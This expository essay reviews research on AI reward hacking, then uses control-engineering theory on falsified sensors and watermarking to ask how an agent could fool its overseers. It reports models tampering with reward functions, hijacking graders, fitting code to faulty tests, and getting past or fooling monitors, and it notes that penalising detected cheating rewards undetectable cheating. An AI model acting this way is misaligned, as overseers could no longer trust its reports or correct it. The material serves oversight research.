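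None of these searches could succeed, so the final answers would not have revealed them. Gui found them by reading the commands in the transcripts. The environment was read-only, so the experiment could detect attempts to exploit a gap but couldn't measure how readily the models would edit a test. Gui believes the models learned the habit in training environments that leaked answers. The searches are consistent with this, but the transcripts don't show where the habit came from.

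### Reward hacking in production training

Companies also train models on environments much like these tests. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers published a study of models trained on synthetic documents and the company's real coding environments. According to a later post, *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the study found strong and consistent misalignment beyond the coding tasks. The post's own experiment used only reinforcement learning. Its model learned to cheat and sometimes found new cheats in unfamiliar environments, but did not become misaligned more broadly. The synthetic documents may explain the difference, but the two experiments were not a controlled comparison.

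In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 production environments that they knew were hackable. In simulated tests, the model tampered with its own reward function and tried to hijack a grader. It also attacked other computer systems to get an answer key, something it never did before this training. When there was no obvious grader, it appeared well behaved. The researchers knew what to look for because they had chosen the training environments, and they say ordinary behavioural tests would hardly have revealed the problem.

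Cheating also occurs outside such experiments. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation seemed mainly to be trying to understand the evaluation's scorer.

Developers now mention reward hacking in their system cards, the documents they publish about a model's behaviour and risks. OpenAI acknowledges in its card for GPT-5.6, quoted by R&D World, that the model cheated on tasks and fabricated research results. *Reward Hacking*, a second-hand summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a subtler case, in which the model reran the same code to try to get a lucky measurement. A fabricated result falsifies the record, but every reading from these reruns could be accurate. If one run in ten is unusually fast,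 eight more runs have a 57% chance of including at least one fast result (1 − 0.9⁸), even though the code has not improved.

### One set of runs, three results

Evaluators who detect cheating still have to decide how to count it. METR (2026) faced this problem when trying to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a higher detected cheating rate than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains this horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time.

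| How METR counts detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| as failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| not at all: it discards those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The examples METR describes are gaps rather than tampering. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

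The way an evaluator scores cheating can greatly change a model's measured success rate. Suppose a model attempts a task ten times, with three honest successes, three honest failures and four cheats. Its success rate is 30% if the cheats count as failures, 50% if the evaluator discards them and 70% if they count as successes. The evaluator wants to know how the model would have done in those four runs without cheating, but the transcripts don't show this. Counting the cheats as failures assumes that it would have failed every time, discarding them assumes that it would have succeeded half the time, as in the other six runs, and counting them as successes assumes that it would have succeeded every time.

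That last assumption is doubtful if models cheat more on hard tasks. Roth and colleagues found that they do, but Zhong and colleagues found the opposite on ImpossibleBench. In Sol's case, discarding the runs also left METR without data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

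### Cases that nobody detects

All these rates leave out cheating that nobody noticed. In its 2025 report, METR compared its two detection methods, a monitoring model and a search for high scores, on the same runs by an older Claude model. Together they found five cases. Both methods found two of these, the monitoring model alone found another two, and the search alone found one.

The overlap between the two methods gives a rough estimate of how many cases both missed. The monitor caught two of the three cases that the score search found. If it catches two-thirds of all cases, the four it found imply about six in total, one more than the two methods found together. But this assumes that the methods miss cases independently. Both could easily miss a subtle cheat with an ordinary score, and comparing their results would not reveal it.

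Zhong and colleagues could directly measure how many cheats their monitors missed, because they already knew which runs were cheats. The monitors caught 86–89% of them on the short programming problems but only 42–65% on the SWE-bench tasks. They were like a vault owner who has the command log but doesn't understand what the commands do. In one case, the monitor accepted Claude Opus 4.1's explanation that it was preserving "backward compatibility", when it had fitted the code to the faulty test.

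Checks for tampering can also raise false alarms. Some researchers run a second, hidden set of tests and look for code that passes only the visible ones. *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that an ordinary programming mistake can produce the same pattern.

A falling rate would also be hard to interpret. METR warned in 2025 that penalising the cheating a monitor catches also rewards cheating it can't catch. The block-moving agent in Uesato and colleagues' simulation similarly learned to tamper below its detector's threshold. In 2026 METR found some reassurance in how openly Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also have noticed worse tendencies. If a later model misbehaved much less in this way, METR would worry that the model had learned to evade detection.

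Most of the evidence comes from software. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) included tasks other than coding among its eight settings, and every leading model tested exploited a specification. Few of these cases resemble a camera feed replaced with looped footage, however. Researchers who suspect that a model has tampered with a software test can restore the original file and rerun the code, but the owner of the vault can't rerun the night of the theft and would need another sensor that the agent hadn't tampered with.

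## How many honest sensors are needed to recover the true state?

If an attacker can falsify at most k sensors, the owner can always recover the true state only if any two different states give different readings on more than 2k sensors. When every sensor measures the same quantity directly, the owner needs 2k + 1 sensors, at least k + 1 of them honest. This result comes from secure state estimation, a branch of control engineering concerned with reconstructing a system's state from sensor readings when some of them have been falsified.

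Engineers developed the theory for power grids, chemical plants and vehicles. Shoukry, Nuzzo and colleagues (2014), in *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks*, describe three ways to attack a sensor. Malware such as Stuxnet can alter readings on the computer that processes them. An attacker can also change the data as it crosses a network, or fool the sensor from outside. Some of the same researchers had already shown that spoofing the speed sensors of anti-lock brakes can make drivers lose control of their cars. The same mathematics applies to all three attacks, whether the attacker is an outsider or the agent itself.

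### One quantity, several sensors

Suppose three noiseless thermometers measure the same constant temperature and read 5, 5 and 9. If at most one of them is false, the temperature must be 5, because any other temperature would make at least two of them false. But if two may be false, the temperature could also be 9, because an attacker could have set the first two to the same wrong value. With only two thermometers, reading 5 and 9, the owner knows that at least one is false but not which.

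To recover a single quantity when up to k of p sensors have been tampered with, the owner needs p ≥ 2k + 1, the condition that Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues (2015) use in *Secure State Estimation*. The owner can then go by the majority, as an agent can with decoupled feedback. The number of sensors needed stays the same even if the attacker coordinates the false readings and makes them arbitrarily large.

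### The linear model

Most systems have a state with several components that changes over time, and different sensors measure different parts of it. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, use the model

x(t+1) = A x(t)

y(t) = C x(t) + a(t).

The state x(t) is a list of n numbers, and the matrix A determines how it changes from one step to the next. The list y(t) holds the readings of the p sensors, and each row of C describes what one sensor measures. The attacker adds a(t) to the readings. Its entries are always zero for honest sensors and can be any number at any time for attacked ones.

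At most k sensors are under attack. The set of attacked sensors stays the same, but the owner doesn't know which sensors are in it. The owner knows A and C. The equations leave out any commands the system receives, because the owner can calculate their effect on the readings and subtract it.

Without attacks, a system is observable if the readings over time determine the starting state, and therefore every later state. If the first n steps of readings don't determine the starting state, later readings won't either, because in a linear system they are combinations of the first n.

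A vehicle on a straight track shows the difference. Its state is its position q and velocity v, with

q(t+1) = q(t) + v(t), v(t+1) = v(t).

A position sensor alone makes this system observable, because two successive readings also give the velocity. A velocity sensor alone does not, because its readings are the same wherever the vehicle started.

A system is k-sparse observable if it remains observable no matter which k sensors are removed.

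### The 2k theorem

The main theorem is that the owner can reconstruct the state exactly, no matter which k sensors the attacker falsifies or how, if and only if the system is 2k-sparse observable. The factor of two arises because the owner has to compare two explanations of the same readings, and each may involve a different set of k falsified sensors.

To see that the condition is sufficient, suppose two different starting states could produce the same readings, each with at most k sensors attacked. At most 2k sensors are attacked in at least one of the two cases, so at least p − 2k are honest in both. These sensors give the same readings for both states. But if the system is 2k-sparse observable, their readings determine the starting state, so the two states can't be different.

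To see that this condition is necessary, suppose the system becomes unobservable when some set of 2k sensors is removed. Then two different states, x and x′, produce identical readings on all the remaining sensors. We can split the 2k sensors into two groups of k. If the true state is x, the attacker can make the first group report what it would report under x′. If the true state is x′, the attacker can make the second group report what it would report under x. Either way, the first group's readings match x′, the second group's match x, and the remaining sensors' readings fit both, so the owner gets the same record from two different states.

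Fawzi and colleagues prove the theorem in an equivalent form that is often easier to use. For every nonzero difference z between two states, the difference must eventually show up in the readings of more than 2k sensors:

|supp(Cz) ∪ supp(CAz) ∪ … ∪ supp(CAⁿ⁻¹z)| > 2k,

where supp lists the sensors whose entries are not zero. If a difference shows up in only 2k sensors, the attacker can make half of them support the wrong state.

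Suppose the vehicle on the track has two position sensors and one velocity sensor, and the attacker can falsify one of the three. The first position sensor reads 0, 1, 2, the second reads 10, 11, 12, and the velocity sensor reads 1 throughout. Two of the sensors are honest, but the owner can't tell where the vehicle is, because the velocity reading fits both sequences of positions. To recover the true state despite one falsified sensor, any difference in state must show up in more than two sensors, and a difference in starting position alone shows up only in the two position sensors.

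A third position sensor solves the problem. Removing any two of the four sensors now leaves at least one position sensor, which is enough to determine the state. If the attacker adds 10 to one position sensor's reading, the other two still agree on the correct position. Three position sensors would tolerate one attack even without the velocity sensor.

With only two position sensors, though, the velocity sensor can expose a careless attack. If the second position sensor had read 10, 12, 14, implying a velocity of 2, it would have contradicted both the velocity sensor and the first position sensor. Since only one sensor can be false, it would have to be the second position sensor. An attacker who adds a constant to the true positions avoids contradicting the velocity sensor, because the implied velocity stays the same.

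### Detecting an attack without correcting it

Detecting an attack takes fewer sensors than recovering the state. If the system is k-sparse observable, the owner can detect any falsification of up to k sensors. At least p − k honest sensors remain, and they determine the state, which determines what every other sensor should read. Any false reading therefore makes the record inconsistent with every possible state, so the owner knows there has been an attack, though perhaps not which sensors were falsified.

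In *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015), Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues explain both conditions by comparison with error-correcting codes, which add enough redundancy to a message for it to survive some errors. For example, sending 0 as 000 and 1 as 111 lets the receiver correct one wrong digit or detect two, because the codewords differ in three places. In secure state estimation, the state is the message, and each sensor's whole series of readings counts as one symbol.

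Let θ be the largest number such that the system stays observable after any θ sensors are removed. Then the records of any two different states differ in at least θ + 1 sensors, so the owner can detect attacks on up to θ sensors and correct attacks on up to θ/2, rounded down.

| Sensors | θ | Attacked sensors the owner can correct | Attacked sensors the owner can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| two thermometers | 1 | 0 | 1 |
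| three thermometers | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| one position sensor, two velocity sensors | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| two position sensors, one velocity sensor | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| three position sensors, one velocity sensor | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| five position sensors | 4 | 2 | 4 |

In the third row, the owner can't even detect an attack on the position sensor, because no other sensor measures position.

Mishra and colleagues give an example with five sensors and θ = 3. Two states produce the same reading on the first sensor and different readings on the other four. If the second and third sensors' readings match one state and the fourth and fifth sensors' readings match the other, either state could be the true one, with two sensors attacked. Three of the five sensors are honest in both cases, so a majority of honest sensors is not always enough to recover the true state.

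### Which requirements can the owner check?

The theorem gives a condition for tasks about states to be posable. Let Ω contain every run in which the attacker falsifies at most k sensors, and let the checker see the joint record of all p sensors. If the system is 2k-sparse observable, runs with the same record have the same states, so a checker can decide every task about states. Otherwise, two runs with different starting states share a record, and a task that accepts only one of those states is not posable.

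This is consistent with the proof about the vault. With a single camera, one attack can replace the whole record with an exact fake. The bound k removes such runs from Ω. To make one state look exactly like another, the attacker would have to falsify every sensor on which the two states differ, and there are more than 2k of those.

Once the checker has recovered the state, it can also calculate the attack, because a(t) = y(t) − C x(t). It can therefore check a requirement such as "the camera is always honest", if "honest" means that the camera's reading matches the state.

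An owner can check some requirements with fewer sensors than the theorem requires for recovering the full state. With two position sensors and one velocity sensor, any one of which may be false, the owner can check "the vehicle never exceeds speed 2" but not "the vehicle stays left of marker 5". A difference in velocity shows up in all three sensors, because two vehicles with different velocities can't stay at the same position. The owner can therefore recover the velocity but not the position, and doesn't need another sensor if they care only about speed.

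All of these guarantees depend on k, which the owner cannot confirm from the readings. If the owner assumes that at most one thermometer is false, they will conclude from readings of 5, 5 and 9 that the temperature is 5. They will be wrong if the attacker has falsified the first two.

### Why 35 sensors may not tolerate one attack

Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost every linear system tolerates the maximum number of attacks, which is the largest whole number below p/2. "Almost every" here means that if someone picked the entries of A and C at random from a continuous distribution, the probability of an exception would be zero.

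But real systems aren't random. The velocity sensor on the track is an exception because the coefficient of position in its reading is exactly zero. If it reported v + 0.001q, the three sensors would in theory tolerate one attack. However, to infer the position from that sensor alone, the owner would have to divide differences between readings by 0.001 twice, which would amplify any noise by a factor of about a million.

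A power network that Fawzi and colleagues simulate is another exception. It has five generators, and its state is ten numbers, the rotor angle and frequency of each generator. Of its 35 sensors, 34 measure power, and one measures the rotor angle of the first generator. Losing that one sensor makes the system unobservable, because the power readings depend only on differences between angles. If that sensor could be attacked, the theorem rules out any guarantee of correcting, or even detecting, an attack on a single sensor. Fawzi and colleagues therefore assume in their simulations that it can't be attacked.

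Protecting one critical sensor can help more than adding many ordinary ones. Another option is to change how the system behaves. Fawzi and colleagues consider a plant whose local controller has a secure connection to the sensors, while a remote monitor receives the same readings over links that an attacker can reach. If the controller can steer the whole state, engineers can generally design it so that the monitor tolerates the maximum number of attacks.

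For the vehicle, the controller could apply the rule v(t+1) = 0.5v(t) − 0.1q(t), which brings it to rest at position 0. The velocity then depends on the vehicle's earlier position, so the monitor can calculate the position from two velocity readings. Any one of the three sensors is now enough to determine the state, and the monitor can correct one attack without new hardware.

Fawzi and colleagues show that controlling a system safely without reconstructing its state wouldn't take fewer honest sensors. If some control rule can bring the state to zero fast enough despite attacks on any k sensors, then the state can also be reconstructed despite those attacks.

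### How can a computer find the state?

The theorem gives the condition under which the readings determine the state, but the owner still has to compute that state. The simplest method is to try every set of p − k sensors and check whether a single state is consistent with all their readings. In a 2k-sparse observable system, any set that passes gives the right state, because at least p − 2k of its sensors are honest and their readings are enough to determine the state.

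The number of possible sets of attacked sensors grows quickly, from 3,003 with 15 sensors and 5 attacks to about 834 million with 35 sensors and 12 attacks. Fawzi and colleagues define an optimal decoder, which looks for the state that can explain the readings with the fewest attacked sensors. They point out that this problem is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. Calculating how many attacks a given system tolerates is also hard.

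Their practical alternative replaces the number of blamed sensors with the total size of the discrepancies:

minimise Σᵢ ‖Yᵢ − Oᵢx‖ over x,

where Yᵢ is everything sensor i reported and Oᵢx is what it would have reported from starting state x. This is a convex problem, which computers can solve efficiently. For the readings 5, 5 and 9, the sum is 2|5 − x| + |9 − x|, and it is smallest at x = 5, the median. The answer would be the same if the third reading were 9,000, whereas an average would change enormously.

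The shortcut can fail even when the optimal decoder succeeds. Suppose the third thermometer reports three times the temperature. The true temperature is 5, and the attacker changes the third reading from 15 to 27, which corresponds to a temperature of 9. The optimal decoder still returns 5, because 5 requires only one sensor to be wrong, while 9 requires two. But the convex decoder returns 9, because it minimizes the total discrepancy, which is 12 at a temperature of 5 and 8 at a temperature of 9.

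Fawzi and colleagues give the exact condition for avoiding such errors. Every difference between two states must change the readings of any k sensors by less in total than it changes the rest. Here, a difference of 1 degree changes the third reading by 3 and the other two by 2 in total, so the condition fails. Rescaling the third sensor would fix this example, but a system with many state variables may have no scaling that works for every difference.

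In simulations of the power network, the convex decoder recovered the state in all 200 runs with up to four attacked sensors, and in more than 90% of runs with up to twelve. The researchers chose the attacked sensors at random. An attacker who studied the network could choose a more damaging set, so these rates are not guarantees.

Shoukry and colleagues also report cases in which the convex method gives wrong answers. Their program, IMHOTEP-SMT, keeps the exact problem but searches for a solution more efficiently. One part of the program proposes which sensors are under attack, and another checks whether a single state explains the readings of the rest. If none does, the second part returns a small group of sensors that can't all be honest, which rules out every proposal with no attacked sensor in that group.

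In the earlier example, the sensors read 5, 5 and 9, and at most one reading is false. The program first treats every sensor as honest and finds that the first and third contradict each other. It then treats the first sensor as false, but the second and third also contradict each other. A single attack can explain both contradictions only if the third sensor is false.

A contradiction among fewer sensors rules out more proposals. Shoukry and colleagues prove that, with p sensors and k attacks, every contradiction can be reduced to a group of at most p − 2k + 1 sensors, which limits the number of rounds in the worst case. With 15 sensors and 7 attacks, the limit is 105 rounds, compared with 16,384 if the program ruled out only one proposal at a time. With 5 attacks, the limit is 5,005 rounds, compared with 4,944 for ruling out one at a time, so the proof doesn't guarantee an improvement.

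In practice the method can still be faster than trying every set of sensors. Mishra and colleagues tested a version of it on systems with up to 15 sensors, a third of them under attack. With 15 sensors, it was about ten times as fast. The comparison covered only the search, since they had already calculated a state estimate for all 3,003 sets.

### What changes when the sensors are noisy?

Noise makes honest sensors disagree, so the owner can no longer treat every disagreement as an attack. Mishra and colleagues assume the noise follows a known Gaussian distribution. For each set of p − k sensors, they run a Kalman filter, a standard algorithm that combines a model's predictions with noisy readings. They then check over a long period whether the readings differ from the filter's estimates by about as much as noise alone would cause.

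The set that passes may still include an attacked sensor, but the attack can't do much damage. If the system is 2k-sparse observable and the period is long enough, the average squared error is very likely to be almost as low as if the attacker had chosen the k sensors whose loss would increase the error most, and the owner had known which they were and ignored them. No method can guarantee a smaller error, because an attacker can set those k sensors to zero, so that they carry no information.

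In one test, two of five sensors were attacked. Of the ten possible sets of three sensors, only the honest set passed the check. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the system and the noise statistics and has unlimited computing power, but it assumes the attacker cannot predict future noise.

Shoukry and colleagues assume instead that the noise never exceeds a known limit. Suppose three thermometers read 5.0, 5.8 and 9.0, at most one is false, and the rest are accurate to within 1 degree. The third reading is incompatible with both of the others, so it must be false, and the temperature lies between 4.8 and 6.0.

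A subtler attacker might set the third reading to 6.8. Three honest sensors could then give these readings at a temperature of 5.9, so the owner has no proof of an attack. If one sensor may be false, the temperature could be anywhere from 4.8 to 6.8. The owner can still confirm that it is below 7, but not that it is below 6.5. With noisy sensors, the owner can therefore tell whether the state meets a requirement only when the state is far enough from the limit.

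The methods described so far assume that the set of attacked sensors stays the same. Fawzi and colleagues consider this realistic if taking over a sensor takes much longer than estimating the state. *How to Secure Distributed Filters Under Sensor Attacks* (He, Ren and colleagues, 2020) lets the set change at every step, as long as it never contains more than a known number of sensors. Its method also needs no central computer. Each sensor keeps its own estimate of the state and repeatedly averages it with its neighbours' estimates.

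The filter designed by He and colleagues limits how much any one reading can change an estimate. If a reading differs from the prediction by more than a threshold β, the filter treats the difference as β. A low β reduces the damage from false readings, but it also reduces how much honest readings can correct the estimate. They prove that the estimation error stays bounded if β and the other settings satisfy a condition, which they relate to sparse observability.

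### Attacked commands and nonlinear systems

An attacker may also change the commands that reach the machinery. A log would then record what the controller sent but not what the machinery did. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (Showkatbakhsh, Shoukry and colleagues, 2019) covers attacks on up to s sensors and up to r actuators, the devices that carry out commands. The state can be recovered, possibly with a delay, if and only if it can still be worked out when any 2s sensors are ignored and the actions of any 2r actuators are unknown.

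The number of attacked sensors must still be less than half the total, but some systems can tolerate attacks on all their actuators. Suppose the vehicle has three position sensors and a motor that changes its velocity. If the attacker controls the motor and one sensor, the other two sensors still give the same position. The owner can then work out the current velocity from the next position, whatever the motor does in the meantime, and so knows the velocity one step late.

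The result would change if the attacked actuator could shift the vehicle's position directly. The attacker could then cancel the vehicle's motion at every step, and the position sensors would show it standing still whatever the value of its velocity variable.

The comparison with error-correcting codes doesn't depend on linear equations. Mishra and colleagues point out that the same conditions hold for any noiseless nonlinear system if sparse observability is defined in the same way. The calculation becomes harder, though. *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) extends the IMHOTEP-SMT search to differentially flat systems, a class of nonlinear systems whose states and commands can be calculated from certain outputs and their rates of change. The program still proposes which sensors are under attack, but checking each proposal now involves nonlinear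 constraints.

The vault's owner can skip this calculation if each sensor independently shows whether the diamond is there. Suppose the owner adds a scale under the pedestal and a light beam that the diamond interrupts. Removing the diamond changes all three honest readings, so the owner can recover the truth even if one sensor is compromised. If the agent loops the camera footage and the diamond disappears, the scale and the beam both show that it is gone. The owner can then go with the majority and check "always diamond" against the vault's true state. But a glass replica of the right weight would fool all three sensors at once, so a single act of tampering would exceed the bound of k = 1 compromised sensor.

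## Which sensor attacks remain undetectable?

An attack remains undetectable if the readings it leaves could also have come from a system that nobody attacked. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, made this precise for linear systems. Let y(x₀, u, t) be the readings at time t when the system starts in state x₀ and the attacker injects the signal u. The attack is undetectable if there are starting states x₁ and x₂ such that

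y(x₁, u, t) = y(x₂, 0, t) at every time t.

The left side is what the owner receives, and the right side is an attack-free run, possibly from a different starting state. This is the identical-trace condition from the vault proof, applied to the task "nobody tampers". The vault fits the definition if the starting state includes the thief's skill, because a night with a clumsy thief and an untampered camera then produces the same footage as a night with a skilled thief and a looped camera feed.

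The attacker in this theory knows the system's equations and its full state at all times, and has unlimited computing power. The attacker can falsify sensor readings, act on the physical system, or both.

### False readings that fit the equations

Power grid operators estimate the grid's state from more meters than they need and check that the readings agree. In 2009, Liu, Ning and Reiter showed that false data can pass this check if it is consistent with the grid's measurement equations.

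Two lines feed a junction. Each has a meter, and a third meter measures the total. Readings of 3, 4 and 7 are consistent. If an attacker raises only the first reading to 5, the sum is wrong, but if the attacker also raises the total to 9, the readings are consistent again. To avoid detection here, the attacker has to falsify at least two meters. In general, the true readings are Cx, where x is the state and the matrix C maps states to readings. The attacker adds Cz for some false change z in the state. The result is C(x + z), which is what untampered meters would show in state x + z.

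A check of this kind uses readings from one moment at a time. Pasqualetti and colleagues call it a static monitor, and prove that it can't detect any attack on the physical state, because the true readings always fit some state. A dynamic monitor also uses the equations of motion. Suppose a vehicle moves at constant velocity and its only sensor reports positions 0, 1, 2, 3. If the attacker adds 5 to the last reading, the vehicle seems to jump, and a dynamic monitor would flag it. If the attacker adds 0, 1, 2, 3 instead, the readings become 0, 2, 4, 6, which match those of a vehicle moving twice as fast.

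Some undetectable attacks involve no false readings, such as cancelling a vehicle's motion at every step while its position sensors accurately show it standing still. The general condition covers this case too. In a linear system the owner can subtract one run from the other, which turns the definition into

y(x₁ − x₂, u, t) = 0 at every time t.

An attack is undetectable if, from some starting state, it would produce readings of zero forever. Control theorists call the system's motion under such an attack its zero dynamics.

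### Replayed readings

An attacker who doesn't know the equations can record real readings and play them back. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant, is the best-known case. *Dynamic Watermarking* (Satchidanandan and Kumar, 2016) reports that it recorded 21 seconds of sensor values before each attack. It then replayed them in a loop while the centrifuges ran fast enough to tear themselves apart, so neither the alarm software nor the control room staff detected anything unusual. As with the ten-second camera clip, the repetition could have exposed so short a loop, but a longer recording would have avoided the problem.

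The standard alarm compares each reading with a Kalman filter's prediction. When a replay begins, the prediction is briefly wrong, because the filter has been following the live system. Whether this mismatch grows or shrinks depends on the matrix (A + BL)(I − KC), where L is the controller's gain and K is the filter's. If the matrix is unstable, the mismatch grows until the alarm goes off. If it is stable, the mismatch dies away and the filter tracks the recording. For example, if the system has one state variable and the matrix is just the number 0.5, less than 0.1% of the mismatch is left after ten steps. *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (2021) describes the detector as completely useless in the stable case. Well-designed control loops are often stable in this sense, which leaves them vulnerable to replay.

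### A secret signal in the commands

In 2009, Mo and Sinopoli proposed a remedy now known as physical watermarking. The defender adds a small random signal to each command and checks whether the readings respond to it. An old recording contains only the response to earlier signals, so this check can expose it.

Jang (2026), in *On the Invariance of Risk-Sensitive LQR Gain Under Input Randomization*, gives a simple version of the statistic. Let z(t) be the reported state, ū(t) the command the controller intended, and e(t) the secret signal, with covariance Σ. The residual is

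r(t+1) = z(t+1) − A z(t) − B(ū(t) + e(t)).

With honest readings, the residual is just the random disturbance w(t), which has nothing to do with e(t). If the readings are τ steps old, it becomes

w(t−τ) + B(ū(t−τ) + e(t−τ) − ū(t) − e(t)).

The last term is the response missing from the recording. Over time, the product of the residual and the secret signal averages 0 for honest readings and −BΣ for a replay.

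Suppose there is one state variable, with B = 1, a disturbance variance of 1 and a watermark variance of 0.25. The expected average product is then 0 without an attack and −0.25 under replay. Over 64 steps, the average without an attack has a standard deviation of about 0.06, so the two cases are four standard deviations apart.

The watermark also disturbs the system it protects. In Satchidanandan and Kumar's formula for a simple stable loop, the mean-square deviation of the state is proportional to the disturbance variance plus the watermark's contribution, so this watermark makes it 25% larger. A watermark with a quarter of the variance would add only about 6%, but the defender would need 256 steps to reach the same confidence. *Sequential detection of Replay attacks* (2020) likewise reports that, in a simulated system of four water tanks, the detection delay rises sharply once the watermark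 is weak. Jang states the design problem as choosing Σ to maximise the probability of detection within a limit on the added control cost.

### How much can a watermark guarantee?

Without a watermark, a malicious sensor can produce a more convincing fake than a recording by simulating the whole plant. It has access to the control policy and the readings it has reported, so it can compute every command, add simulated noise with the right statistics, and report the result without measuring anything.

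Satchidanandan and Kumar prove that a secret signal stops this, even if every sensor is malicious. The defender runs two tests on the reported readings. In the first, the defender subtracts everything the model predicts, including the secret signal's effect, and checks that the remaining variance equals that of the natural disturbance. In the second, the defender leaves the secret signal's effect in and checks that the variance is larger by exactly the amount the signal contributes.

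The proof relies on the sensor being unable to separate the secret signal e from the disturbance w. It can measure only their combined effect, be + w. Let v be the distortion that the sensor adds to the disturbance. Passing both tests requires v to be uncorrelated with e. Since the sensor measures only the sum, v must then be uncorrelated with w as well. The first test therefore forces the average of v² to be zero.

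This seems to conflict with a theorem of Pasqualetti and colleagues, who prove that injecting a test signal, such as a watermark, doesn't reduce the set of undetectable attacks, even if the attacker doesn't know the signal. They explain that some attacks are harder to detect than replay. A replay discards the true readings, including the response to the watermark, but a cleverer attacker can add to the true readings and leave that response intact.

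The two theorems are compatible because v can be zero even when the reported state is wrong. If d(t) is the gap between the reported and the true state, then v(t+1) = d(t+1) − a d(t), so v stays at zero if the gap follows the system's own dynamics. Take a cart whose position changes only by the command and the disturbance, so that a = 1. A sensor that adds 10 to every true position, from the first reading on, has v = 0 and passes both tests. With a = 0.9, the gap has to shrink by a tenth at each step to keep v at zero, and less than 1% of it is left after 44 steps. This is why Satchidanandan and Kumar can guarantee accurate readings only for stable systems.

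Their guarantee is also about averages over unlimited time, which a short burst of false readings doesn't change. They describe how to make the tests finite, with a bounded delay, but a theft that ends within that delay would still succeed. They assume an honest actuator, a known linear model and a secure network.

*Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to cameras without a known model, which brings it close to the vault. In the paper's simulation, a robot arm steers by camera towards a target while a human arm moves nearby. One neural network compresses each image to 64 numbers, and another predicts how those numbers should change in response to the watermarked commands. When the attacker replayed old images, the system raised an alarm in 29 of 30 runs without an earlier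 false alarm, after a median of 1.23 seconds. Without the watermark, it detected the attack in none of 30 runs.

It also raised false alarms in 6 of 30 clean runs. At that rate, if one run in a hundred were under attack, only about one alarm in twenty would be genuine. Whether that is acceptable depends on what an alarm triggers. In this experiment, an alarm brought the robot to a controlled stop, and the number of attacked runs in which the robot came within 3 cm of the human arm fell from 20 of 30 to none.

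The vault's owner could do something similar by flashing a lamp at secret, random moments and checking the footage for the flashes. Old footage would fail this test, but the glass replica would pass, because glass lights up too. A watermark can show that the footage is live, but not that the object on the pedestal is a diamond.

### Temporal logic against an adversary

Some researchers build the adversary into the planning problem instead of trying to detect it. Ramasubramanian, Clark and colleagues (2019), in *Secure Control under Partial Observability with Temporal Logic Constraints*, model a defender and an attacker who act at the same time, each with only imperfect observations of the state. The defender has to satisfy an LTL formula whose propositions refer to the hidden state. The aim is a policy for the defender that maximises the probability of satisfying the formula against the worst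 attacker policy:

max over defenders, min over attackers, P(formula satisfied).

Both players use finite controllers, which are automata that choose actions based on the latest observation and a limited memory. Combining the two controllers with the world and the formula's automaton gives a single Markov chain. The probability of success is the probability that this chain ends up in a set of states that it keeps revisiting and that meets the formula's conditions.

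In the paper's example, a robot on a six-cell grid must keep returning to a goal and never enter an unsafe cell. An attack lowers the chance that the robot moves as intended from 0.8 to 0.6. The attack changes how the robot moves but not how its sensors depend on the state. A designer could still represent a looped camera in this framework by making "looped" part of the state, as in the vault example.

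The guarantee covers only attackers in the model, and the optimisation assumes that the defender knows the size of the attacker's controller. The algorithm that proposes controllers is sound, in that every structure it returns gives a nonzero probability of success, but that probability may be small. The algorithm can also miss solutions that exist.

More importantly for the vault, this guarantee covers planning but not checking. As with a reward over histories, a planner with the right model can choose to guard the vault even though the owner can't tell from the footage which nights were successful.

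### What changes when the controller is the suspect?

In most of this work, the controller is on the defender's side. The closest precedent for one that isn't is the insider. Satchidanandan and Kumar describe a former employee who sent harmful commands to the sewage system of Maroochy Shire in Australia, and Pasqualetti and colleagues point out that authentication and encryption don't help against someone with authorised access. Neither group considers a learning agent that runs the plant and gains from false readings, so the comparison below is an inference from the theory's assumptions, and none of these authors prove it.

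| Assumption | Why the agent may break it | What could restore it |
|---|---|---|
| At most k sensors are false | one network may connect it to all of them | sensors with separate wiring and storage |
| The attacker doesn't know the watermark | it issues the commands that carry the watermark | a separate device that adds the signal afterwards |
| An honest controller chooses the commands | it chooses them itself | a command log it can't edit |
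| The designer's model includes the attack | it may find effects that the designer missed | inspection of the outcome |

The first row matters most for redundant sensors. Showkatbakhsh and colleagues consider their limit on the number of attacked channels realistic if attacking each new channel takes a long time. An agent that already reads all the sensors over one network may need no extra time to falsify them all, in which case 2k + 1 sensors give no more protection than one.

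Physical separation can bring the limit back. The scale under the pedestal could have its own battery and recorder, with no connection to the building's network. Where the monitor sits matters as well. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) defines undetectable attacks differently for a monitor at the control station, which receives readings after any tampering on the way, and one beside the plant, which gets them before. If the agent occupies the control station, the second position is the better one. But separation only blocks tampering through the network. An agent with robot arms can still put a glass replica on the scale. (Whether new sensors can keep up with such an agent is also disputed in work on eliciting latent knowledge.)

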